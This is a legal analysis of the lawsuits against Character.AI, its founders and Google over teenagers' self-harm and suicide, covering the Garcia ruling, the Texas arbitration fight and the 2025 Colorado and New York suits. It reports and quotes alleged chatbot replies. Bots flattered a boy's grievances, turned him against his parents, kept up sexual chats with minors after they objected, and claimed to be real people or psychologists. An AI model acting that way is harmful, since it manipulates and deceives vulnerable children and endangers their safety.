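# Lawsuits against Character.AI over teenagers' self-harm and suicide after Garcia v. Character Technologies

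## Who sued Character.AI after the Garcia case, and on what legal grounds?

Character.AI, made by the California start-up Character Technologies, is an app on which people chat by text or voice with artificial characters, including figures from films and games, celebrities, tutors, self-described therapists and romantic partners. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Over the next eleven months five more families, in Texas, Colorado and New York, sued over harm to their children. All of them sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent Alphabet. Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and no court ever ruled on whether the allegations in them were true.

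### The app and its founders

The complaint of a Texas mother who sued under her initials, A.F., describes how a Character.AI character produces its replies. Someone, usually another user, fills in a short form with a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, an opening greeting and perhaps a longer "definition", which most often consists of sample dialogue. The company's large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a conversation, uses the form as context and writes the reply. The person who filled in the form cannot read other people's chats with the character. *Testimony of A.F* (2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, includes the whole complaint as an attachment.

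According to the same complaint, the app was rated 12+ in Apple's store until July 2024. A.F. had set her son's phone to block anything rated above 12+, so he could download Character.AI without asking her. CBS News reported that by the time of the 2025 suits, the app was rated 17+ in Apple's store and "Teen" on Google Play.

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, gave the same subcommittee the main court papers of her case, which include both sides' accounts of the founders' history. In Garcia's account, Shazeer and De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November, founded Character Technologies and opened the app to the public about a year later. In May 2023, Google supplied the company with cloud computing and specialised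 chips and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed the company's model and rehired both founders and several key staff.

Garcia and the later families allege that the founders set up a separate company to do what Google's safety rules forbade, then returned to Google. Shazeer denies this. He stated in a sworn declaration that safety concerns and Google's policies had nothing to do with his leaving, that he wanted to show what the technology could do through an entertainment app, and that for nearly two years he did not consider returning.

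### Garcia's case and the order of May 2025

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando. Her son, Sewell Setzer III (S.R.S. III in the caption), downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to her complaint, he withdrew to his room, quit the basketball team and saw a therapist who did not know about the app and blamed social media. The complaint reproduces sexual and romantic exchanges with the bots, as well as his last messages, from February 2024. In those, he asked a Daenerys Targaryen character what would happen if he came home to her right then, and the reply urged him to. He died soon afterwards. Garcia has testified that her lawyers have read more messages from his final minutes, but that she may not see them because Character Technologies claims them as trade secrets.

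The defendants moved to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed. She dismissed one, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the conduct did not meet Florida's high bar for outrageousness and was directed at Garcia's son rather than at her. Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case. The founders, who argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, could raise that objection again after 90 days, and Shazeer did so in August.

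Two parts of Conway's order mattered most to other families. She treated the app as a product, but only where the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. She also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The company had compared its bots to computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. Conway answered that the comparison was not enough and that the company had to show in what respect the two are alike. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a decision that a company hands over to an AI tool still expresses a human choice.

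The title of the law firm Akin's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), overstates the ruling, because the judge postponed the First Amendment question. Character Technologies then asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free-speech group FIRE supported the request, as it describes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

The order helped later plaintiffs mainly by showing that the defendants' broadest objections, which would have ended any such case before the evidence came out, could fail. Surviving a motion to dismiss also opens discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Shazeer alone had produced about 430 documents by mid-August 2025.

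But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so a judge in Texas, Colorado or New York could follow it or ignore it. The product ruling was the firmer of the two, but it applied Florida law, and Conway noted that courts elsewhere are split on whether social media platforms are products. The speech ruling would be easier to apply in other states because it concerns the US Constitution, but it decided very little.

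### The later suits

The Texas families sued five months before Conway's order, the other three families four months after it.

| Case and court | Number | Filed | Plaintiffs | Harm alleged | Counsel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.F. and A.R. v. Character Technologies, Eastern District of Texas | 2:24-cv-01014 | 9 December 2024 | A.F. for her son J.F., 17; A.R. for her daughter B.R., 11 | Self-harm, violence towards parents, sexual exploitation | Social Media Victims Law Center; Tech Justice Law Project |
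| Montoya v. Character Technologies, District of Colorado | 1:25-cv-02907 | 15 September 2025 | Parents of Juliana Peralta, 13 | Suicide | Social Media Victims Law Center; McKool Smith |
| E.S. v. Character Technologies, District of Colorado | 1:25-cv-02906 | 15 September 2025 (probable) | E.S. and K.S. for their daughter T.S., 13 | Obscene conversations, isolation | Social Media Victims Law Center; McKool Smith |
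| P.J. v. Character Technologies, Northern District of New York | not announced | 16 September 2025 | P.J. for her daughter "Nina" J., 15 | Sexual role play, attempted suicide | Social Media Victims Law Center; McKool Smith |

Details of the three 2025 suits come mainly from the Social Media Victims Law Center's announcement, which lists case numbers for Colorado but not for New York. The filing dates come from Law360's docket listings, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) and *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). The E.S. case number comes directly before Montoya's, so the court very likely opened both cases on the same day. The announcement also appears to swap the surnames of Juliana Peralta's parents. NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter's Suicide* (2025) names them as Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, which agrees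 with the docket.

Including Garcia's case, that makes five suits. A trade report from the same month, Mealey's' *Character Technologies Facing 3 More Suits Over Chatbots' Harm To Minors* (2025), counted six known suits, but the law center lists only five. The most likely explanation is that Mealey's counted the two Texas families separately, since they are unrelated and only share a complaint. Mealey's may instead have mistakenly included a suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) also counted six suits in October, but across both companies. This explanation is less likely, because Mealey's was counting only suits over Character Technologies' bots.

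Kentucky's attorney general has since brought a state case under the state's data protection act and other laws, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In August 2026, seven months after the companies agreed to settle with the earlier families, the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a new suit in northern California against Character.AI, its founders and Google.

### The lawyers and their strategy

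The Social Media Victims Law Center was involved in all five early cases. Matthew Bergman founded it in Seattle in 2021 to bring injury claims against technology companies, and he and his colleague Laura Marquez-Garrett appear on the Texas complaint. Meetali Jain's Tech Justice Law Project, which looks for cases that could shape the law on new technology, joined them for Garcia and for the Texas families. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on product design, supplied expert advice, according to its *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals How Character.AI's Inherently Dangerous Product Designs Harm Children* (2024). The law firm McKool Smith was co-counsel on the 2025 suits and also appears in the Texas docket listing, Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* (2024).

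The plaintiffs' lawyers built their cases on the design of the app because claims about what a chatbot said face several legal obstacles. American courts have long refused to treat words and ideas as products, and the First Amendment protects even ugly speech from most lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields internet publishers from liability for what their users post. Claims that the app lacked an age check or imitated a human typist are more likely to overcome these obstacles.

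Another attraction of strict product liability is that it makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if no one was careless. The law center openly says it wants harm to users to cost companies enough that they consider safety from the start.

### The claims, and the answers to them

The Texas complaint has ten counts, including a children's privacy claim and one for unjust enrichment (profit that would be unfair to keep). Six legal theories matter most, and Conway's order is the only ruling on similar ones.

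A design defect is a danger that a feasible safer design would have avoided. The plaintiff must show that the defect was in a product and caused an injury. The Texas families said the company could have made Character.AI safer by restricting it to adults, offering parental controls, stopping its bots from using "I" and "me", and dropping the "um"s and the three dots that make it look as if somebody is typing, among other changes. The companies argued that Character.AI is a service, not a product. Conway focused on the source of the harm. She cited decisions that refused to apply product liability to violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books, where the harm came from ideas. She also cited a Florida decision that applied it to the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted a driver into hitting someone.

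The app's design is harder to separate from what its bots wrote than it seems. Garcia complained about both the missing age checks and what the bots wrote about sex and suicide, and Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". At a trial, the defence would surely have tried to separate the two again.

A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must show that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and that the missing warning led to the injury. A.F. alleged that she relied on the 12+ rating and would have kept the app from her son had she known the risk. In Garcia's case, the defendants objected that she had not claimed that she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's devices. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring such a claim. Google separately argues that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition,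 sets the ratings in its own store.

An ordinary negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm caused by the breach. The parties disputed duty because Florida law does not usually hold one party responsible for another's suicide unless it had custody of that person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia's lawyers argued that control over the app was similar to custody. Conway did not accept this, but she found a duty on the ground that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions.

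Negligence per se replaces the general standard of care with a specific law that protects people like the victim. Garcia relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity live online in front of a child under 16. The company replied that nothing in her complaint amounted to simulated sexual activity. Judge Conway allowed the claim to proceed largely because neither side had argued the point properly, so her ruling gives other plaintiffs little support. The equivalent count in the Texas complaint refers to laws against the abuse and solicitation of minors but doesn't name a specific statute.

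To support their claims under state deceptive trade practices laws, the families pointed to bots that insisted they were real people and bots with labels such as "Psychologist". Florida's law requires a deceptive or unfair act that caused actual damage. The company argued that Garcia had not shown that any deception injured her son. Conway found it sufficient that Garcia alleged he believed the characters were real. She also noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he took the therapist bots for licensed professionals.

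The last theory, aiding and abetting, would make Google liable. It requires an underlying wrong, actual knowledge of it and substantial assistance. To show knowledge, Garcia cited internal Google research on the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which she believes Character.AI was built. To show assistance, she alleged that the app could not have run without Google's chips and computing power. Conway found both allegations plausible and also allowed a claim that Google had supplied a defective component.

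Google told KTVZ in September 2025 that it and Character.AI are "completely separate, unrelated companies" and that it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. The statement is hard to reconcile with a $2.7 billion licence, though it may be accurate on design, and it does not address the allegation about computing power. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead an AI ethics team at Google, said in a sworn declaration for Garcia that she and her co-authors had warned colleagues there about systems that mimic humans in 2020, before Character Technologies existed. The families' evidence therefore suggests that Google knew of the general risk, but it does not show that Google knew this particular app was defective.

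### Free speech, and who writes a character's lines

The First Amendment defence applies to every claim. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, Character Technologies compared Garcia's case to a 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne, in which parents blamed the song "Suicide Solution" for their son's death. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution similarly told Bloomberg Law that much great literature sets out to manipulate the emotions, that *Romeo and Juliet* romanticises teenage suicide, and that juries should not decide whether that was reasonable. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried more about governments, because if a chatbot's output has no protection, a state could dictate what chatbots may tell people about gender or marriage.

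Bergman replied that the output doesn't communicate anyone's thoughts. It is "purely a process of statistical correlation", and once the designers have set rough parameters, the bot generates text without their direction. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, took a middle position that may hold up better. She argued that the output could be speech and still be unprotected, as threats and incitement are.

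Users set up most of the characters, so Section 230 might protect the company if a character's lines belong to the user who created it. Bloomberg Law noted that no defendant in the chatbot cases had invoked that law as of October 2025, but the Texas families had prepared for it. They alleged that the greeting is the only text a user writes, and that the company's model generates everything else and often overrides the user's wishes, so a bot told not to behave sexually may still do so. They conceded that the form influences the replies. Nobody outside the company could measure how much, and Conway also called the degree uncertain.

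The families argue against Section 230 immunity by describing the company as the sole author of what its characters write, while Bergman argues against First Amendment protection by describing the output as having no human author. The families' positions are in tension, but both can be true, since a company can build and control a machine without intending any particular sentence it produces. A defendant would still have challenged the apparent inconsistency, but no court got far enough to hear the argument.

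## What did the two Texas families allege, and why did their case go to arbitration?

The Texas suit concerned two children who used Character.AI. J.F., an autistic boy who was 17 when the case began, had hurt himself and attacked his mother when she took his phone. B.R., an 11-year-old girl, had allegedly spent almost two years in sexualised chats. Their mothers, A.F. and A.R., gave both accounts in their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), and A.F. repeated her son's story to the Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

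### How J.F. changed, in his mother's account

The complaint describes J.F. before 2023 as a kind boy who hugged his family and adored his little brother. His parents taught him at home because his school had not followed his special education plan. They banned social media and limited his free screen time to two hours a day. Around April 2023, when he was 15, he began using Character.AI without their knowledge.

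Within months he had almost stopped talking and had lost twenty pounds, and he had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He flew into rages about screen time, threatened to report his parents for child abuse and tried to run away. A psychologist and other therapists could not find the cause. A.F. searched his phone in September and found nothing. When she took it again in late October, he punched, kicked and bit her. In early November she took it while he slept and found a message urging a younger sibling to download Character.AI, which led her to the chats. She also found photographs of injuries he had inflicted on himself, and he told her the app had taught him how. A.F. testified that he had since needed psychiatric hospital care and was living in a residential treatment centre.

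Character Technologies disputes the dates. In a March 2025 court filing, it stated that J.F. opened his account on 1 July 2023, under a false name, and that the mobile app did not exist until 23 May. So he can't have downloaded it in April, though he may have used the website earlier without an account. The later date does not badly damage A.F.'s story, since she also alleged that her son did well at home until around the summer of 2023. But her case depends heavily on the order of events, so a defence lawyer would have pressed her on the dates.

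### What the bots wrote to him

The complaint reproduces screenshots that A.F. took from the phone. The most serious ones are about self-harm. According to the complaint, a character called Shonie raised the subject without J.F. asking, and described how it had hurt itself when sad. It presented this as a secret that might make J.F. stop loving it. The families' lawyers compare the exchange to grooming, in which an adult shares secrets with a child to build trust. The case summary on the website of Tech Justice Law, one of their firms, *A.F., on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies*, goes further and states that multiple chatbots "instructed and encouraged" him to harm himself. The passages quoted in the complaint support the claim of encouragement better than the claim of instruction, which rests mainly on what J.F. told his mother.

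A different character blamed J.F.'s parents for his self-harm. When he wrote that he planned to show them his injuries so that they could help, the character replied that they did not "sound like the type of people to care". He answered, "You're right." This is probably the most damaging exchange in the complaint, because J.F. was about to ask for help and the character discouraged him.

Many of the other chats are about ordinary family friction. A.F. had encouraged her son to take up drawing and promised him an electric pencil sharpener, then forgot to buy it. When he complained to a character called Astolfo, it replied that this would fit his parents' "pattern of ignoring and neglect". A character modelled on the singer Billie Eilish called him a spoiled kid and urged him to "just do something about it". Other characters cited the Bible to argue that Christians were sexist and hypocritical,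 and J.F. later stopped going to church.

The best-known reply came after J.F. had complained about screen-time limits. The blog post Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Complaint in A.F. on behalf of J.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024) transcribes it from an image in the complaint. The character said it was sometimes not surprised to see news such as "child kills parents after a decade of physical and emotional abuse". The lawyers put this under a heading that accuses the company of encouraging J.F. to murder his parents. That overstates the reply, which expresses understanding for such a killing but doesn't propose one. It was still alarming to send to a teenager who was already violent at home.

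The complaint has less evidence about sexual content and psychotherapy. In one screenshot, a character posing as a relative made a sexual advance and continued after J.F. objected. In another, a character labelled as a psychologist wrote that it was almost as if J.F.'s parents had stolen his childhood. A.F.'s lawyers call this psychotherapy without a licence.

One character, however, asked J.F. to promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to "call a hotline or something" first. The families' lawyers disclosed this themselves and used it to argue that the app had no system-wide safeguard, so whether a child in danger heard about a hotline depended on which character he was talking to.

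### What the screenshots can prove

Character Technologies called the messages "allegedly received" but did not challenge their authenticity in its March 2025 filing. If the messages are genuine, they show that the app sent these replies to a minor. It is unclear how typical the replies were, because A.F. captured only a fraction of the chats and her lawyers naturally chose the worst. The company holds the rest. More chats may be on J.F.'s iPad, but he changed the passcode and refuses to unlock it, so his parents keep it in a safe.

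A language model can also answer the same request differently each time. In the families' own tests, a tester set up a character called Clean Talker, told it never to swear, and asked it for a list of curse words. It gave a list immediately in one chat, but in a fresh chat it hesitated before giving a few. A single screenshot is therefore weak evidence of how the app usually responded, though it is good evidence that the app could respond that way.

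The chats also do not establish that the app caused J.F.'s decline. He got worse after he began using it, but anxiety and fights with his parents may have led him to spend more time with a sympathetic chatbot. Both could be true if the app worsened a crisis that had other causes. Full, dated chat logs would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, and the families could have demanded them in discovery.

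### From bad replies to a defective design

To win on product liability, the families had to show that the way the company built the app caused such replies. Their lawyers offered three explanations.

One is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. Developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that take their side. When J.F. wrote that his parents "tend to be overprotective to a degree", a character went further and called them "way too protective". Sycophancy makes a model pleasant to talk to, but it can also turn a teenager's passing complaint into a grievance.

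The lawyers also attribute the bots' replies to the training data. They argue that internet forums contain plenty of outrage at parents and grooming, and that the replies mirrored both. This is plausible for any large model, but the lawyers had no direct evidence of what data Character Technologies used to train its own.

The lawyers also allege that the company favoured long conversations over safety. They estimate that it had about 139,000 subscribers paying roughly $10 a month, while its running costs were $30 million a month. They infer that the real value lay in the intimate data users typed in, which the company could use to train its model. They allege much of this "on information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for things they believe but can't yet prove.

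The sycophancy argument seems the strongest, because it matches the screenshots and because a company can train and test a model to resist sycophancy. The complaint also proposes simpler changes, such as referring any user who mentions self-harm to outside help, whichever character the user is talking to. That change would not require anyone to establish why the model wrote what it did.

### B.R. and the demand to take the app offline

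B.R.'s story takes up only eight paragraphs. She was nine when an older child at a youth group her mother ran showed her Character.AI. She downloaded it, presumably by giving a false age, and used it for almost two years before A.R. found out in October 2024. A.R. alleges that it repeatedly exposed her daughter to sexual conversations and led her to behave in sexualised ways too early.

Character Technologies pointed out that the complaint quotes no messages to B.R. The company also said her account dated from 19 August 2024, only two months before her mother's discovery, but acknowledged that she might have had other accounts or used the app without one.

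The lawyers' tests partly fill this gap, though they cannot show what B.R. saw. In August 2024 a tester posing as a 13-year-old opened an account, and the app recommended a character called "CEO", which then engaged in sexual role play. The tester wrote 80 words and the bot wrote 4,135. Some of the tester's lines invited the bot to continue, so the transcript is better evidence of missing safeguards for children than of a bot acting without encouragement.

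B.R.'s age gave the families a claim that J.F. could not bring. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires covered websites and apps to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A.R. said nobody had asked for her consent. One obstacle to the claim was that the act covers only services that are aimed at children or know that a user is a child. B.R. had probably claimed to be older, although the complaint alleges that both children told the bots they were minors. Another obstacle was that Congress left enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, and gave parents no express right to sue.

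Besides damages, the families asked the court to order Character.AI offline until the defendants could show they had fixed its dangers. The order would cover adults too unless the company introduced reliable age checks. They also asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", which means making a company give up models it trained on data it had no right to use.

Google told Michigan Public (2024) that "user safety is a top concern for us". Character.AI's founders did not respond. In its March 2025 filing, Character Technologies wrote that it "cares deeply about the well-being of its users" but that the claims had no legal merit. It had introduced some protections for minors in October 2024, on the day Garcia sued. The Texas families called its safety measures illusory, partly because when a tester asked a bot about the app's new disclaimer, the bot still insisted it was a real person.

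### Why the case went to arbitration

Arbitration is a private hearing before a paid decision-maker, without a jury. Every version of Character.AI's terms of service has required it for nearly all disputes. American law lets minors cancel, or "disaffirm", most contracts they make, and the families tried to use this right in their complaint. Each mother disaffirmed on her child's behalf "any and all" agreements with the defendants "in their entirety". The mothers also said that they had not agreed to anything themselves, and that any contract with the children was unconscionable (too unfair to enforce) or against public policy.

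On 10 March 2025 the defendants asked the court to send the case to arbitration. Google and the founders argued in one motion that the terms bound the parents even though they had not signed them, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025). Character Technologies filed a separate motion, which A.F. attached to her testimony.

The company first pointed to its sign-up screens, where J.F. had to tick a box to accept the terms and B.R. had to click past a notice that joining meant agreeing to them. It argued that the children's consent was the relevant one because the mothers were suing only as representatives. The terms also contained a delegation clause, which lets the arbitrator decide whether the agreement to arbitrate is itself enforceable. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), the Supreme Court held that judges must enforce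 a delegation clause unless a party challenges that clause specifically.

Character.AI argued that a contract existed because a minor's contract is valid until the minor disaffirms, or cancels, it. The mothers had disaffirmed the whole contract without singling out the delegation clause, so the company said an arbitrator had to decide whether the disaffirmance was effective. Two federal appeals courts had already taken this view of minors' contracts. The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Texas, had sent a similar dispute over mental capacity to an arbitrator in 2002.

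The result follows fairly directly from *Rent-A-Center*, although it sounds circular for a child's click to determine who decides whether that click is binding. The company probably had the stronger argument in March 2025.

As a fallback, the company argued that a minor cannot cancel a contract and keep its benefits. It pointed out that somebody had used B.R.'s account on 31 December 2024, three weeks after she sued. The families had also written in their complaint that J.F. would go back to the app "the first chance he gets". They meant this as evidence of addiction, but the company cited it as evidence that he still accepted the contract.

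On 23 April 2025 Judge Roy Payne granted the defendants' requests for arbitration. His brief order cited only "reasons orally assigned", according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025), so it gave other courts no written reasoning to follow. The lawsuit was stayed (paused), which meant the families could return to court if the arbitrator ruled for them.

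### A.F.'s complaint about the process

A.F. told the senators that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, and that the contract capped the company's liability at $100. Her testimony is the only source given here for that figure, as the company's motion does not mention a cap. If she was right, the dispute over disaffirmance affected how much the family could recover as well as where their case would be heard. If an arbitrator had upheld the whole contract, the claim might have been worth less than the cost of bringing it, unless the cap proved unenforceable.

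She also said the company had made clear that refusing to arbitrate would mean years of appeals. This is plausible because a defendant that loses a motion to compel arbitration can appeal immediately, and since *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023) the trial court must pause the case during the appeal. The company's motion cited that decision. The families therefore faced a long delay even if they defeated the motion. Her account does not make clear whether they eventually stopped resisting arbitration.

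She said the company refused to take part after her side started an arbitration to void the contract. She also said it had recently compelled her son to give a deposition (pretrial questioning under oath) while he was in a mental health institution, against the advice of the staff treating him. She did not explain how to reconcile the refusal with the deposition, and the subcommittee heard only her side.

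### The arbitrator's ruling and the return to court

Two weeks after she testified, one of the two families told the court that it had won a partial award (an arbitrator's decision on some of the issues) and asked for its case to resume, as Mealey's *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025) reported on 1 October. Later in October, a magistrate judge lifted the stay on one child's claims. According to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025), the family had reported that the arbitrator found that those claims fell outside the arbitration provision.

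Neither report names the child, but J.F. is more likely. His mother had just testified about an arbitration to void the contract, and he had recently given a deposition. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same lawyers represented both families and may have started an arbitration for each.

The arbitrator's reasoning is also uncertain. The arbitrator probably accepted the disaffirmance, which would have left no agreement to arbitrate under. A.F. had described the purpose of the arbitration in those terms. "Outside the provision" could instead mean that the clause did not cover this kind of claim, but that would be surprising, because it covered "any and all disputes or claims" between the user and the company, including those that had already arisen. If the arbitrator did accept the disaffirmance, the company succeeded in having an arbitrator decide the question but lost on the question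 itself, and the process delayed the family by about six months.

After the claims were reopened, Law360 reported on 7 January 2026 that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle the suits over injuries to underage users.

### Would another judge have kept the case?

Another judge in the same Texas district refused to send a family's case to arbitration in *Bishop v. SZ DJI*, decided on 30 September 2025. Volker (2025) summarises the ruling in *Arbitration in the Fifth*. The family had bought a camera drone, and only the son, a minor, downloaded its app and clicked to accept the terms. The court held that he had validly disaffirmed any agreement to arbitrate. It added that a contract a minor has cancelled cannot bind people who never signed it. That reasoning would have helped A.F. and A.R. against Google's argument that the terms bound them too.

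*Bishop* came five months too late to influence Payne, and it may not contradict him. Volker's summary does not mention a delegation clause, and without one a judge would ordinarily decide the question of disaffirmance. The case supports the families' position that a minor can escape a click-through contract, but it may not help them argue that a judge, rather than an arbitrator, should decide the question.

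A federal judge in California sided with companies on that second question in December 2025. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, a minor had disaffirmed "all contracts" with the defendant, almost the same wording the Texas families had used. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the dispute to an arbitrator because a minor who wants a court to rule must specifically disaffirm the delegation clause (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025, *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*). Lawyers for later families could add a sentence doing so, but that might not be enough everywhere. The federal appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states also requires the challenge to that clause to rest on different grounds from the challenge to the whole agreement, and a child's age is the same ground for both.

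## What did the three suits of September 2025 allege?

J.F.'s mother accused Character.AI's bots of encouraging her son to hurt himself. The three families who sued in September 2025 alleged mainly that their daughters became so dependent on the bots that they withdrew from other people. They also alleged that the app did not bring in a human when two of the girls wrote that they wanted to die, and that the bots had sexual chats with all three girls. In the gravest case, Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023.

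### What Juliana told Hero

Juliana was an honour-roll pupil who loved art and music. Her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, had the family charge its devices in the hallway at night, and Montoya occasionally checked the apps on her daughter's phone. Juliana downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 without their knowledge. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reports that Apple's store rated the app 12+ at the time, so she did not need their approval. The complaint describes a quick decline in her mood and schoolwork, and growing silence at the dinner table. Montoya noticed that Juliana was moodier and always on her phone, but "just chalked it up to growing up", she said in CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide*.

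The police report, which the family received six months after Juliana's death, noted that Character.AI was open on her phone. Montoya did not know the app and associated it with her daughter's interest in Disney and anime. She learned what the chats contained only in 2025, when a consultant helped her retrieve them.

Most of the conversations were with Hero, a character modelled on a figure in the video game *Omori*, or at least those are the ones journalists have read. The Post's reporters saw 300 pages, and CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) reports that *60 Minutes* did too. This part of the case therefore has better support than most of what the families alleged.

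The early chats are about classes and quarrels with friends. When Juliana said her friends were leaving her out, Hero answered, "I'll never leave you out Kin!", using her name in the app. Later she told it 55 times, by the programme's count, that she felt suicidal, which is on average more than once every two days while she had the app. Montoya put the number at "over 52" when she spoke about a Colorado chatbot bill in 2026. The two counts probably differ in which messages they include.

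According to the complaint, as reported in Gold's *More families sue Character.AI developer*, Juliana told Hero in October 2023 that she was about to write her suicide letter. Hero begged her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." It also suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt and advised her to keep an appointment with a therapist. But its tone stayed cheerful as her messages grew darker, and the complaint alleges that it repeatedly encouraged her to come back to the app.

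Kiowa County Press' *Parents say Colorado chatbot bill wouldn't do enough to protect kids* quotes Montoya as saying that the bot "never offered help, a resource, nor alerted anyone to intervene". The claim that it never offered help is too strong, given the advice about therapy, but the rest fits what journalists have reported. Hero's answers would have been fairly good coming once from a school friend, but most friends would have told an adult after the tenth or twentieth such message. The company had not built a way for Hero to do that.

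### The sexual chats and the journal

The only sources for what other characters wrote to Juliana are the complaint and her mother. Montoya told CBS News that 10 to 20 bots had sexually explicit conversations with her daughter and that Juliana started none of them. The Star's *AI chatbots sexually abused children in the US* reports that Juliana replied "quit it" to one graphic message and the bot went on to describe non-consensual acts. The complaint calls these chats her "first and only sexual experiences" and argues that a human adult who wrote the same things to a 13-year-old would have faced a criminal investigation.

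The "quit it" exchange is strong evidence that a bot could carry on after a child objected. Without the full logs, it is harder to know whether it's true that Juliana never started a sexual chat. That matters less, because the company could have stopped its bots from writing sexual messages to a 13-year-old no matter who started the chat.

Juliana also wrote "I will shift" over and over in her journal. Laura Marquez-Garrett, one of the family's lawyers, recognised the phrase from the journal of Sewell Setzer III, Megan Garcia's son. In their report on Juliana's death, police took the phrase to refer to moving one's consciousness from the current reality to a desired one. Her parents' lawyers suggest that both children believed they could join their chatbot characters by dying.

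The app need not be the source of this striking coincidence, because the two teenagers could have found "shifting" independently in online forums, where people discuss it. But the complaint says Juliana discussed the idea with Hero. If she did, Hero's replies about it would be much better evidence than the matching journals, because they would show whether it encouraged the belief, questioned it or simply played along.

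### Did the app cause her death?

Juliana's parents say that she had mild anxiety but was doing well before she found Character.AI. Her decline began within weeks of the download, which supports their account. But she was also starting a new school year and having trouble with friends. She posted about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, and one post appeared to refer to suicide. Her mother had noticed enough to book a therapy appointment, but Juliana died about a week before it. A defence lawyer would have argued that she was already in danger and that the chats only recorded it.

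Montoya told The Washington Post that the app was the only place Juliana spoke of wanting to die. The social media post makes that doubtful. Still, Marquez-Garrett said the posts did not stand out, and one ambiguous post is very different from 55 messages to the same character.

Techdirt's *Human Problems* calls such claims "a stretch" because so many overlapping factors shape a suicide. That is a fair warning about the evidence, but it does not defeat the claim in law. Most deaths have several causes, and a plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant was the only one.

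Montoya would like to think that without the app, her daughter would have kept turning to her for help, but nobody can check that. It is easier to argue that Juliana might have lived if the app had alerted someone. Montoya had already arranged therapy for seemingly common teenage troubles, so she would very probably have acted faster had she known what her daughter was writing every other day. Christine Yu Moutier, a psychiatrist at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told The Washington Post that the right support at a critical moment can tip a person towards surviving. Showing Juliana a hotline number would have been a weaker remedy than calling her mother, because Juliana might have ignored the number.

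The hotline message was plainly feasible in 2023. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had for years shown crisis numbers to people who searched for or posted about suicide, while Character Technologies added its own pop-up only around October 2024. Alerting parents is harder. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a plan to do it for ChatGPT on 16 September 2025, the day after Juliana's parents sued. His announcement is some evidence that such a design is possible, but weaker evidence that a company was careless not to have one two years earlier.

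The companies might also have tried to partly blame the parents. Anthony May, founder of the firm Need An Attorney, told NTD that parents have a duty to supervise devices and that more supervision would have been appropriate once Juliana needed outside help. Montoya and Peralta could reasonably reply that they did supervise, and that the store's rating let a 13-year-old install the app without asking them.

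### How American law treats suicide

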